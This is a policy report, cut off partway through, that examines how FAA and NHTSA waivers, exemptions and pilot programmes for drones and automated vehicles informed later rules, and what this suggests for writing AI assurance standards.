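# How joint government and industry programmes shaped the rules for drones and automated vehicles, and what they suggest for AI assurance standards

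## What the joint programmes were and the problem they addressed

Since about 2012, governments have run joint programmes to test drones and automated vehicles with the companies that build or operate them, partly to find out what the rules should be. In some programmes, a regulator let companies fly where the ordinary rules forbade it and collected the results. In others, companies sat on committees that recommended rules, or worked with officials on technical standards. Two agencies of the US Department of Transportation feature in most of the American cases: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for motor vehicles.

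AI assurance means testing, auditing and certification that give outsiders justified confidence in claims about an AI system. The people who write its standards face a similar problem, because the technology is already in use and companies hold much of the evidence about it.

### Rules written for a person at the controls

Anyone who operates an aircraft in the United States must keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft", a requirement the FAA adopted in 1968. It drew on older regulations, which were written for pilots on board and reflected a concern that they were too busy with "cockpit duties" to look out. When the FAA (2016) issued its first general rule for small drones, it concluded that a person on the ground could not meet the requirement, because they do not have the view from inside the moving aircraft.

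Certification requirements were another obstacle. US law defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate or fly ...", so even a drone weighing a few pounds needed an airworthiness certificate. Anyone who flew one for hire needed at least a commercial pilot's certificate, which requires 250 hours of flight time. The FAA acknowledged that this training taught people to fly crewed aircraft and did not cover hazards specific to small drones, such as losing the control link.

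The federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) have the same kind of gap for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions. One standard requires a display of the selected gear in view of the driver, so that the driver does not shift into the wrong one. NHTSA reasoned in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that a vehicle with an ADS and no manual controls has no driver who could make that mistake. Zoox, a robotaxi company, asked for exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for wiping and defrosting the windscreen, according to a notice from NHTSA (2026). A brake pedal is also legally required, but NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop that requirement for vehicles that only software will drive, as Transport Topics reported.

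Regulators need little evidence to remove the requirement for a gear display, but deciding what should replace the human is much harder. They had to decide, for example, how far away a drone must detect a light aircraft and how often an automated driving system may misjudge a cyclist, and they had few records to go on. The FAA (2022) told Congress that there had been so few drone accidents that finding their root causes would depend on flight data. But nobody could lawfully fly without approval, so the FAA had to start approving flights before it could learn much about what to approve.

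NHTSA faces an extra difficulty because the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires each standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms" (NHTSA, *New Manufacturers Handbook*, 2026). The agency can write such a standard for a brake hose, but it has not yet worked out how to write one for driving as a whole. In December 2020 it asked the public how it might objectively define and assess the safety of an automated driving system, and in July 2026 it was still developing what it called the "first-ever AV performance standards".

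### Approval before flight, certification by the car maker

The FAA and NHTSA started from opposite legal positions. By default, an aircraft cannot fly until the FAA has approved it and its pilot. According to the NHTSA handbook, the agency does not certify vehicles, and the United States does not require type approval, which is an authority's advance approval of a vehicle model. Manufacturers certify their own compliance and must by law exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA can seek civil penalties afterwards, up to $27,168 per violation in the May 2026 edition of the handbook, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy.

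This freedom extends to unusual designs. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own compliance tests, so a manufacturer may certify a vehicle that those procedures cannot test.

A company that adds an automated driving system to an ordinary car, and keeps the steering wheel and pedals, can meet existing federal standards without NHTSA's permission, although state law may still restrict the car's use. In 2014, by contrast, a drone company could not fly its product commercially without the FAA's consent, and a joint programme was one of the few ways to get it.

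That difference probably explains much of the greater enthusiasm for joint programmes in aviation, though this is inferred from incentives and nobody seems to have measured it. The explanation is consistent with how companies and governments behaved. Three companies approached the FAA in 2015 about research flights that went further than its proposed rule would allow. When the Department of Transportation offered ten places in a drone pilot programme for state, local and tribal governments, 149 applied. The FAA's Partnerships for Safety gave a company with an ambitious plan a single point of entry to the agency, which is very useful to a firm that needs several of its offices to agree. A regulator that controls permission can also ask for something in return. Under the 2016 rule, for example, an applicant for a waiver has to supply data and documents that support its case.

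NHTSA had less to offer companies in return for taking part. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary national programme, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, or AV STEP. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing its reconsideration of the proposal, the public comments and progress on its other ADS work. Because the programme never opened, its withdrawal is little evidence of how many companies would have joined. The agency does have bargaining power over one group, the makers of vehicles that lack the controls the standards require. Zoox, for example, needed an exemption to run its robotaxis commercially and applied for one.

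### From exemption to rule

The usual sequence has five steps, and drones followed it more closely than cars did.

The process begins with a waiver or exemption, which is case-by-case permission to depart from an existing rule, usually with conditions. To get one, a company may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, drone operators still need a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) of the person responsible for the drone. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that these operators must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. A trial then follows and produces data.

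Next, a committee at a standards body such as ASTM or SAE draws on experience to agree on a technical document called a consensus standard. The FAA contributes to these committees, but each standards body decides for itself which standards to develop.

The last step is the rule, which a US agency publishes first as a draft for comment (the proposed rule) and then in binding form (the final rule). Regulators of new technology tend to favour a performance-based rule, which states the result to be achieved and leaves the method open. The gear display standard does the opposite, because it specifies the equipment. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) is closer to a performance-based rule, because three of its four categories of flight are based on the risk of injury to people below.

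A company subject to a performance-based rule needs to know how it can show the regulator that it complies. It can use a means of compliance, which is a method, often a consensus standard, that the regulator accepts as showing that a rule is met. The BVLOS rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 would rely heavily on such methods. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones of up to 1,320 pounds would need no traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would test them against industry consensus standards, and the FAA would accept their airworthiness on that basis.

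Industry would then help write the documents that contain much of the technical substance. This raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Companies often know most about a new machine, so their presence on a committee is by itself weak evidence of capture.

The FAA has described the approach as "operations first" and, in *Drone Normalization* (2026), as "crawl-walk-run", in which small early operations supply data for larger ones. During the 2016 rulemaking, the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations objected to accepting "a lower level of safety in the name of expedience" and wanted a single, lasting framework. Google replied, in effect, that the technology would advance faster than such a framework could be written. The FAA chose to move quickly on the lowest-risk flights, partly because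 they would give it "additional operational experience and data" for the riskier ones.

In practice the steps overlap. The FAA proposed its small-drone rule in February 2015 and, while the rule was pending, issued thousands of exemptions for flights much like those the rule would permit. The agency said it did this to meet the needs of operators who were ready to fly. Many of the exemptions therefore served to let operators fly before the rule was in place, though the agency may also have learned from them.

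Rulemaking is unfinished for both drones and automated vehicles. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final BVLOS rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due on 7 December. Meanwhile, new trials have started. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the first phase of the FAA's BEYOND programme ended in 2025, and *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that the second has up to eight new participants. For vehicles, NHTSA opened an exemption programme to American-built models in April 2025; only foreign ones had qualified before. A month after NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for a voluntary pilot programme for automated vehicles, in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight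 (2026).

The main American federal programmes and rules are these:

| Date | Field | Programme or rule | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2012 | Drones | Congress orders a small-drone rule and opens a route to earlier flights; first exemptions in 2014 | FAA, 2016; FAA, 2026 |
| From 2013 | Drones | Test sites for research flights | FAA, 2022 |
| May 2015 | Drones | Pathfinder research partnerships with companies | FAA, 2016 |
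| June 2016 | Drones | First general rule for small drones, within sight of the pilot or an observer | FAA, 2016 |
| December 2016 | Drones | Partnerships for Safety with individual companies | FAA, 2022 |
| April 2017 | Drones | Pilot programme for drone traffic management, the software services that share flight plans between operators | FAA, 2022 |
| October 2017 to October 2020 | Drones | Integration Pilot Program with state, local and tribal governments | FAA, 2022 |
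| February 2018 | Vehicles | NHTSA asks for comment on rules that obstruct automated vehicles | NHTSA, 2026 |
| October 2020 to 2025 | Drones | BEYOND, first phase | FAA, 2022; Daleo |
| January 2021 | Drones | Final rules on remote identification and on flight over people | FAA, 2022; FAA, 2021 |
| June 2021 | Drones | FAA charters a BVLOS rulemaking committee, a temporary outside group that recommends a rule | FAA, 2022 |
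| March 2022 | Vehicles | Final rule adapts occupant-protection standards to automated vehicles | NHTSA, 2026 |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | Vehicles | NHTSA proposes, then withdraws, AV STEP | NHTSA, 2025; NHTSA, 2026 |
| April 2025 | Vehicles | Exemption programme opens to American-built vehicles | NHTSA, 2025 |
| August 2025 to December 2026 | Drones | BVLOS rule proposed; final version under review | Ryan |
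| July 2026 | Vehicles | Zoox receives an exemption for up to 2,500 commercial robotaxis a year, for two years | NHTSA, 2026 |
| August 2026 | Drones | BEYOND, second phase | AirPro News |

### When a programme counts as having shaped a rule

Agencies routinely say that their programmes informed their rules. The FAA told Congress in 2022 that it was using data from the Integration Pilot Program "to inform new rules, policies, and guidance". That may well be true, but it would be hard to disprove because the statement doesn't identify any specific rule or clause.

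In the rest of this report, a programme counts as having shaped a rule only if a provision of the rule can be traced to the programme's data, to a standard that came out of it, or to its participants. The best evidence is a preamble that gives the agency's reasons, or a rule that cites a standard by name. A committee recommendation that reappears in the rule is somewhat weaker evidence, since the agency may already have been planning the same thing.

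Organisations can shape a rule through public comment alone, as the FAA's 2016 drone rule shows. The draft left open whether operators should be able to apply for waivers. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the National Business Aviation Association and Google, among others, urged the FAA to allow them, and the agency agreed and added a waiver clause. They made their case through the ordinary comment process, which would have happened without any joint programme. The FAA also added the fourth category in its 2021 rule on flight over people in response to comments. When a company both joins a trial and files comments, a clause it asked for is evidence of the programme's influence only if the trial helped bring it about.

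The test misses whatever officials learned by watching flights but never wrote down. It can also attribute a provision to a programme when the agency would have adopted it anyway.

No controlled comparison exists, though one would give stronger evidence of how the programmes affected the rules. The United States has one FAA and one national airspace, so there is no parallel case in which it wrote drone rules without pilot programmes. Officials also chose participants from among applicants rather than assigning them at random. The programmes shared participants too. Eight of the nine governments that completed the Integration Pilot Program went on to BEYOND, and many of the 87 organisations on the BVLOS committee had worked with the FAA before, so it is hard to tell what they learned from each programme. Congress was also setting deadlines. Its 2024 law gave the FAA four months to propose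 a BVLOS rule, so a proposal was due whatever the trials had found.

Comparing drones with cars does not solve this problem, because the two fields differed from the start in who needed permission. Foreign cases help with particular questions, such as whether another country reached a similar rule in a different way. But a country that requires type approval for cars differs from the United States in whether companies need permission, which seems to have determined how willing they were to take part.

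## Waivers and exemptions that allowed operation before rules existed

### Section 333 exemptions for drones

The 2012 law that ordered a small-drone rule also let the Transportation Department decide, under Section 333, that certain drones could fly safely before the rule existed. Companies petitioned the FAA for exemptions on that basis, listing the regulations they could not meet and explaining why their flights would still be safe. The exemptions usually required the pilot to keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight and stay away from bystanders.

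Demand was growing and approvals were slow, so the FAA streamlined the exemption process in 2015. It had allowed more than 5,500 commercial drone systems to fly by the time the Transportation Department's inspector general audited it. *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the audit report, found that the FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether operators met or even understood the conditions of their exemptions. The agency also had no robust system for tracking drone activity. It therefore often had little record of whether operators did what they had promised, and it learned less from these exemptions than their number suggests.

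### How a Part 107 waiver works

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, gave operators general permission for simple flights. Operators who want to do more must apply for a waiver of a particular provision, such as the requirement to keep the drone within sight. They must describe the whole operation and justify the claim that it is safe. For BVLOS flights, they must also explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft.

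The FAA's Flight Standards office reviews requests for riskier operations, such as flight over people or beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Air traffic staff handle requests to enter airspace that crewed aircraft use. The FAA has aimed to decide within 90 days. If it approves a request, it issues a certificate that lets the operator depart from the named provision, often under extra conditions. The basic reporting duty is light. With or without a waiver, operators have ten days to report an accident that causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. The FAA can require more reporting in an individual waiver.

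*Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), a report by the inspector general, found that Flight Standards had refused 73% of early operational requests. The refusals are poor evidence that the proposed flights were dangerous, because reviewers had trouble getting enough information to judge them. The FAA also explained its refusals badly, which can't have helped applicants improve their next request. There was a significant backlog of airspace requests, and the auditors warned that slow answers could lead operators to fly without approval. The FAA had inspected few of the operators with waivers.

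### Air carrier certificates for delivery drones

The FAA cannot use a Part 107 waiver to let a company carry other people's goods for pay beyond visual line of sight. A company that wants to do this needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the regulations for charter and commuter airlines. Those regulations were written for aircraft with a crew on board, so the company usually needs exemptions too. Congress has since replaced Section 333 with a similar power, Section 44807, which the FAA uses for drones and operations that fall outside Part 107.

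The FAA has issued six Part 135 certificates to drone delivery operators, according to *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025), which describes an inspector general's audit from June 2025. Processing took 2.5 years on average at first and later took six to eight months. The first companies certified seem to have done much of the work of figuring out how airline rules apply to drones.

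### Why case-by-case approval does not scale

The audit also found that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, to 134 operators. The two figures measure different things, and McNabb does not break down the larger one. If each waiver counts as one approval, waivers make up less than 1% of the 2023 total. The rest could be other kinds of permission or repeated approvals for the same operators. The FAA was approving far more by 2023, but that is weak evidence that a newcomer could easily get permission.

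Case-by-case review scales badly because FAA staff must assess each combination of aircraft, crew and place, and each new company must file its own paperwork. A general rule lets the agency settle the common questions once.

The FAA has found partial remedies that let one review serve many operators. By April 2024 it had approved exemptions covering 38 models of agricultural drone. Since May 2024 it has also been able to accept a drone traffic management service once, then give a faster review to other operators who want to use it.

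A permission can also be too narrow to support a business. Many BVLOS flights still rely on a visual observer, who watches the sky for other aircraft from the ground. In the FAA's BEYOND trials, operators flew only about 2% of BVLOS flights without one. Paying observers along a route eliminates much of the saving that drones offer.

### Exemptions for vehicles

A company that wants to test a noncompliant vehicle on American roads can apply to NHTSA's Automated Vehicle Exemption Program. After answering follow-up questions, it receives the decision and conditions in a letter. The programme covers research and demonstrations but not commercial service. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026), or little more than one vehicle per project.

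To sell vehicles or charge fares, a manufacturer needs an exemption under Part 555 of the motor vehicle regulations. The law allows four grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
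- Compliance would keep a vehicle off the market even though its overall safety is at least equal to that of a compliant one.

A hardship exemption lasts up to three years and is open only to manufacturers that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year. On any other ground, a manufacturer may build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

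NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes how the agency handles exemption applications. NHTSA announces the application and places it in a public docket, leaving out any parts the company has asked to keep confidential. Once it has enough information, it invites public comment, then publishes its decision and reasons. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption ends can keep building vehicles until NHTSA decides. Anyone may petition NHTSA to end or change an exemption.

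An applicant on the equal-safety ground must describe how its vehicle differs from one that meets each standard, give test results comparing their performance, and list any safety features beyond those the standards require. This comparison works for equipment such as mirrors and wipers, but no federal standard yet measures how well software drives, so a finding of equal safety can leave open whether the automated driving system does this well.

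NHTSA considers how a vehicle drives mainly when it assesses the public interest and sets conditions for an exemption. It suggests, but does not require, that applicants describe their safety case, past mileage and injuries, and the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters in a discussion of the Zoox exemption that the company's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Reuters, carried by Carrier Management, 2026).

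### From Nuro to Zoox

Few companies made much progress under Part 555 before 2026. In 2020 NHTSA exempted the start-up Nuro's R2, a low-speed delivery vehicle that carried no passengers. General Motors sought an exemption in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a passenger shuttle without driver controls, but later abandoned its robotaxi plans, as Automotive Dive reported. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a faster process in June 2025, he said critics had "rightly" faulted the old one for taking years.

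NHTSA blamed the delays partly on incomplete applications and partly on its own practice of setting fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life. It concluded that such conditions were poorly suited to automated vehicles, because a company might start with slow trips in one district and later use new software to drive faster or elsewhere. Officials had to anticipate those changes before granting an exemption.

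Under the new approach, the exemption contains one permanent condition, which subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight. NHTSA sets the detailed limits in a separate operational authorization, which it can revise. This lets the agency approve a small service sooner and tighten or loosen the limits later, but it also moves important decisions to a stage with less public involvement. NHTSA plans to publish each authorization, but its guidance provides for public comment on the exemption and not on later revisions.

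Zoox was the first robotaxi company to go through the new process. It had certified its vehicle as compliant, and NHTSA had opened an investigation. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption for a specified list of vehicles, on condition that it remove or cover its statements of compliance. NHTSA then closed the investigation. The agency decided Zoox's commercial petition faster than earlier ones. NHTSA (2025) announced in September that it had received the petition, Zoox answered the agency's questions in January 2026, and the public could comment until 10 April. NHTSA granted the exemption at the end of July, about ten months after announcing the petition.

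The grant notice from NHTSA (2026) runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and rests on the equal-safety ground. It covers parts of eight standards:

- windscreen defrosting
- windscreen wiping
- lights
- rear visibility
- brakes
- protection from impact with the interior
- window glass
- occupant protection in a crash

Zoox may now charge fares, subject to state and local approval, but may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must publish maps of where they operate and keep its remote operators in the United States.

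Zoox must also keep trained remote assistants available at all times, and its vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The company must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the automated system disengaged. After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and police reports. NHTSA can suspend the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

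On the day it published the grant, NHTSA issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built on or after an exemption's effective date. The interim rule lets the administrator include vehicles built earlier, which could help a company that has already built a test fleet. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time. NHTSA later extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group.

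Robomart had also applied to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board. NHTSA was still making its initial evaluation of the application in July, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

### Tesla's route around an exemption

Tesla did not petition for an exemption before it put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. It told NHTSA that the Cybercab met every applicable standard, although the vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency said it would consider how far Tesla had relied on its own judgement that some standards did not apply. NHTSA has started to revise several of those standards, but the existing versions stay in force until it finishes,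 according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, including how a car without a foot control could meet a brake standard that requires one. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied but marked its entire response confidential. Zoox had also kept parts of its application confidential, but the public could read and comment on the rest before NHTSA decided. If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will have less reason to petition for exemptions, and NHTSA will lose some of its power to demand data in return for permission.

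### Whether exemptions informed or delayed the rules

Night flight shows the clearest link between drone waivers and a later rule. Part 107 originally required a waiver to fly at night. The FAA's 2021 rule on flight over people removed that requirement for pilots with suitable training whose drones had anti-collision lights. Night waivers had usually required both, and the FAA cited its experience with those waivers when it proposed the change. The operation was simple and many operators had done it under similar conditions, which probably made it easier to turn the waiver conditions into a rule.

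The FAA has been much worse at using its wider records. In 2018 the inspector general said it was missing chances to gather information that could shape rules. McNabb reports that seven years later, the auditors found that data from the agency's partnership programmes was of limited use for rulemaking, and that it still did not combine data from all its offices. The agency had improved its forms in the meantime, but that doesn't help much unless it also combines the data they collect.

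For vehicles, it is too early to trace a rule to the Zoox exemption. NHTSA has proposed or planned changes to seven of the eight standards involved, all but the one on window glass. But it proposed the changes on windshield wiping, defrosting and brakes before it granted the exemption, so data from Zoox's commercial service cannot have prompted them. NHTSA had also spent years studying how to adapt its standards to automated vehicles. The new data could matter more for a future standard on driving performance, and Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA imposed the reporting conditions expressly to help develop one.

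Under a standing order, NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, whether or not the vehicle is exempt. It received 517 such reports between June and December 2025. The conditions of Zoox's exemption also require reports of events that usually end without a crash, such as lane departures. These events are more frequent than crashes, so they may reveal a problem sooner, but the reports will cover only one company's vehicle in the places where it operates.

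The first company to receive an exemption gains an advantage, which Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) complains about in its title. NHTSA also consults the applicant about conditions before it grants an exemption, so an early entrant can influence terms that may become a model for others. Later applicants get some benefit too, because they can read Zoox's public filings, and the shorter wait for Part 135 certificates suggests that an agency gets quicker with practice. Nobody has measured how long the first entrant's advantage lasts.

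Exemptions could also delay a general rule by satisfying the companies best placed to press for one and taking up the time of the staff who would write it. The evidence is mixed. The FAA issued thousands of Section 333 exemptions and still finished Part 107 sixteen months after proposing it. It missed Congress's deadlines for both the proposed and final rules on BVLOS flight as the number of approvals grew, but BVLOS flight is also a harder problem, which could explain the delay by itself.

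The limit on vehicle numbers gives exempt companies a reason to keep pressing for a rule. Amazon, which owns Zoox, hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026). That is four times what Part 555 allows. Zoox's present fleet is far below the limit, so the limit will start to matter later, if the company grows as planned. Part 107 sets no comparable limit on how many drones an operator may fly under a waiver.

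## Drone pilot programmes run with local governments

In October 2017 a presidential memorandum created the Integration Pilot Program, in which state, local and tribal governments led drone trials with companies as partners. By contrast, when the FAA grants a company a waiver or exemption, the people who live under the flight path usually have little part in the decision. The program ended in October 2020, as the law required, and the FAA started its successor, BEYOND, the next day.

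### How the Integration Pilot Program worked

The FAA selected ten lead participants in May 2018. One of them, a mosquito control district in Lee County, Florida, later withdrew for lack of money. The nine that stayed were the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, the cities of Reno and San Diego, the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the Memphis airport authority, a Virginia state investment authority, and the transportation departments of Kansas, North Carolina and North Dakota.

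Each participant brought in partners that wanted to fly drones. Memphis worked with FedEx, for example, and North Carolina with the drone maker Matternet and UPS's drone business, UPS Flight Forward. Each team wrote a safety case and an operating plan with routes and drop points. The FAA considered factors such as altitude, the number of people below and nearby air traffic, then granted the necessary waivers and exemptions. The team then flew its missions and sent the agency data about them. In its final report on the programme, the FAA said it tended to approve requests faster when operators focused on questions that would help it make policy, which gave companies a reason to investigate those questions.

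The programme had eight objectives, four from the FAA's founding notice and four from a law that Congress passed in 2018. They included testing technology for BVLOS flight, promoting the American drone industry and finding good ways to balance local and national interests. A trial needs successful flights to promote an industry, but to inform a safety rule it also needs to find out where things go wrong. The objectives gave neither purpose priority.

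### What the flights produced

Participants made more than 21,000 flights, and the FAA reported that none of them injured anyone or damaged property. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if the flights had all been similar, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 7,000 (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a delivery service making 1,000 flights a day would average about one accident a week. The flights also varied, since most were for package delivery and the FAA's count for that category included training flights and return legs without a package.

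The best-known result was the first two air carrier certificates for drone delivery. One went to Wing, Google's sister company, in Virginia, and the other went to UPS Flight Forward in North Carolina in September 2019. UPS worked with Matternet to carry medical specimens across a hospital campus in Raleigh under its certificate. They made 1,663 flights by the end of the programme and cut the average delivery time from an hour to three minutes. The number of certificates has since grown slowly to seven, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

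The police in Chula Vista, part of the San Diego team, sent drones to emergency calls. In 3,900 flights, the police avoided dispatching a patrol 986 times. When a drone arrived first, it took 110 seconds on average. Without drones, officers took about six minutes to reach the most urgent calls. These operations combined several kinds of flight that Part 107 restricted, including flight at night, over people and beyond visual line of sight.

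The results for long-distance inspection were disappointing. Teams in Alaska and Kansas flew drones along pipelines and power lines, using ground radar, equipment on the drone, or both to detect other aircraft. The technology worked over short stretches (five miles of pipeline in Alaska's first phase), but participants found it too expensive to use at scale. By the end of the programme, no operator had a comprehensive solution for flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). This finding is useful because a rule that assumed cheap detection equipment would have permitted a service that nobody could afford to run.

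The FAA also drew on the trials for its internal procedures. It used the participants' operations to test a new process for assessing drone risks, which it supported with an agency order. It gathered data for a method of certifying drone designs based on durability and reliability testing. In September 2022 Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone in the United States to receive a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. These are plausible examples of influence, and more specific than the agency's general statements that the programme informed its rules, but they concern how the FAA applies existing rules.

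### Parachutes and the rule on flight over people

Drone parachutes are a good test of whether a trial result made it into a rule, because both the result and the rule are specific. A drone that fails over a crowd can hurt someone, and a parachute slows its fall. The standards body ASTM published a specification for drone parachutes in 2018. During the pilot programme, North Dakota's team monitored the crowd at a college football event with a parachute-equipped drone. The FAA concluded from the programme that parachutes built to such standards are "a viable tool" for reducing the risk to people on the ground.

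The FAA's rule on flight over people followed in January 2021. Two of its four categories limit how badly a falling drone could injure someone. The injury must be no worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy in Category 2, or 25 in Category 3. A manufacturer can meet the limit by fitting a parachute or by making the drone lighter or softer. The trial result is therefore consistent with the rule.

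The evidence that one led to the other is weak, however, mainly because of the dates. The FAA had already proposed the two energy limits in February 2019, nine months after it chose the participants and before most of the flights. ASTM's first parachute specification also came too early for the programme to have influenced it much. The trial may have reassured officials that operators could meet the limits in practice, or discouraged them from tightening the limits, but neither effect would show in the rule's text. The rule is performance-based and would not need to mention parachutes, so their absence from the text proves little.

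The programmes have a firmer link to what happened after the rule came out. Manufacturers needed a means of compliance, here an accepted way to test how badly a drone would injure a person. Virginia Tech, whose drone centre leads Virginia's team, developed one. According to the FAA's *BEYOND* page, this was the first means of compliance the agency accepted for the rule, in December 2021, and the first drones passed in October 2022. They were three models of AgEagle's eBee X, which met the Category 3 limit. So a participant in the joint programmes wrote the test that put the energy limits into practice. Virginia Tech also runs one of the FAA's test sites and has its own engineering researchers, so it might have done this work without either pilot programme.

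The first drones that manufacturers could declare compliant came 21 months after the rule. Some operators still needed waivers after that. In August 2023 FedEx applied for one to fly over people and moving vehicles beyond visual line of sight at Memphis airport, and it got approval in October. The 2021 rule had dealt with the risk of injury from a falling drone on simpler flights, but FedEx's flights combined several risks.

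### BEYOND and its visual observers

BEYOND began with eight of the nine governments, as San Diego did not continue. The FAA wanted participants to move from flying under waivers to flying under established rules, and to collect data for performance-based standards. It also planned to study community opinion and the social and economic benefits of drones.

The first phase produced 70,563 flights, of which 48,383 were beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). This was many more flights than the earlier programme produced, but almost all of the BVLOS flights still had a visual observer. The Transportation Department's inspector general, auditing the programme in June 2025, counted more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, of which fewer than 763 had no observer.

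A rule for flight without observers has to specify how reliably equipment must detect other aircraft. A sensible first step is for an operator to run the equipment alongside an observer and compare the two. But if the operator records only that the flight was safe, nobody can tell whether the equipment or the observer kept it safe.

The flights also came from few places. McNabb reports that two lead participants accounted for 95% of the BVLOS flights. The two teams presumably flew many of their forty-four thousand flights over the same routes, so the flights provide much less information about terrain, weather and air traffic than the same number over more varied routes would.

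The FAA had set six performance indicators for operations, and participants met only one. One target called for each participant to make eight operational BVLOS flights without an observer in a month, and more in later months. Three of the eight participants partly met it. The auditors judged that only one participant had achieved scalable flight without observers. All eight blamed technical obstacles and the lack of drone traffic management services.

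More progress came in the permissions that individual operators received. In March 2022 Iris Automation, a partner of Reno, flew 107 miles in a day using only its onboard detection system to spot other aircraft. The Choctaw Nation got its first waiver to fly without observers in January 2023, and by October it was flying round trips of more than 28 miles. Dominion Energy, a partner in Virginia, could inspect more than 40 power plants in seven states under a single waiver. The FAA said it would use an approval for Hylio, a maker of agricultural drones on the Kansas team, as the standard template for similar operators.

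Templates like this could save applicants a lot of work, but the flight totals don't include them. They also suggest that participants helped to standardise exemptions, although BEYOND's stated purpose was to move away from them.

The Memphis trials show how long this work can take. In the first programme, FedEx made 690 flights to test aircraft inspection and cut the time for an inspection from three hours to 20 minutes. The FAA expected its review of a larger FedEx plan to help it write a checklist for other airports. FedEx had permission to fly across the whole airport with observers by October 2022, and without them by August 2023. In April 2026 officials, FedEx and the airport authority were still working out which policies needed to change before drones could fly over open runways and taxiways, according to the FAA's *BEYOND Phase II Tabletop Exercise* (2026). Caution is reasonable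 at a busy cargo airport, but these questions remained open after eight years in which the regulator had worked closely with one company at one airport.

### Why so little of the data reached the rules

Four outside reviews between 2022 and 2025 examined how the FAA ran these programmes and used their results. The reviews overlap a good deal and rely partly on the same participants' complaints, so they are not four independent findings. But the FAA accepted the recommendations of the three that were government audits, and its own final report supports some of the criticism.

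The inspector general's first audit, DOT OIG (2022), concluded that the Integration Pilot Program had made progress but had not fully met the expectations of industry and participants. The auditors found problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation. They could not tell when BVLOS flight would become economically viable across the country. Some of these weaknesses carried over into BEYOND, although the FAA had applied lessons from the first programme.

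**Late or unsuitable measures.** In the first programme, the FAA grouped its eight objectives into three "success areas" and judged the results against them. It developed these areas partly from the selection process and an initial analysis of operations, so it settled on its measures of success after the programme was under way. Participants who had already designed their trials could not easily switch to collecting different data. BEYOND had numerical targets, but four of the eight lead participants told the auditors that the targets did not suit their operations. A monthly quota of flights makes more sense for a delivery service than for a team that helps to watch controlled burns, as the Choctaw Nation's did on two days in March 2022.

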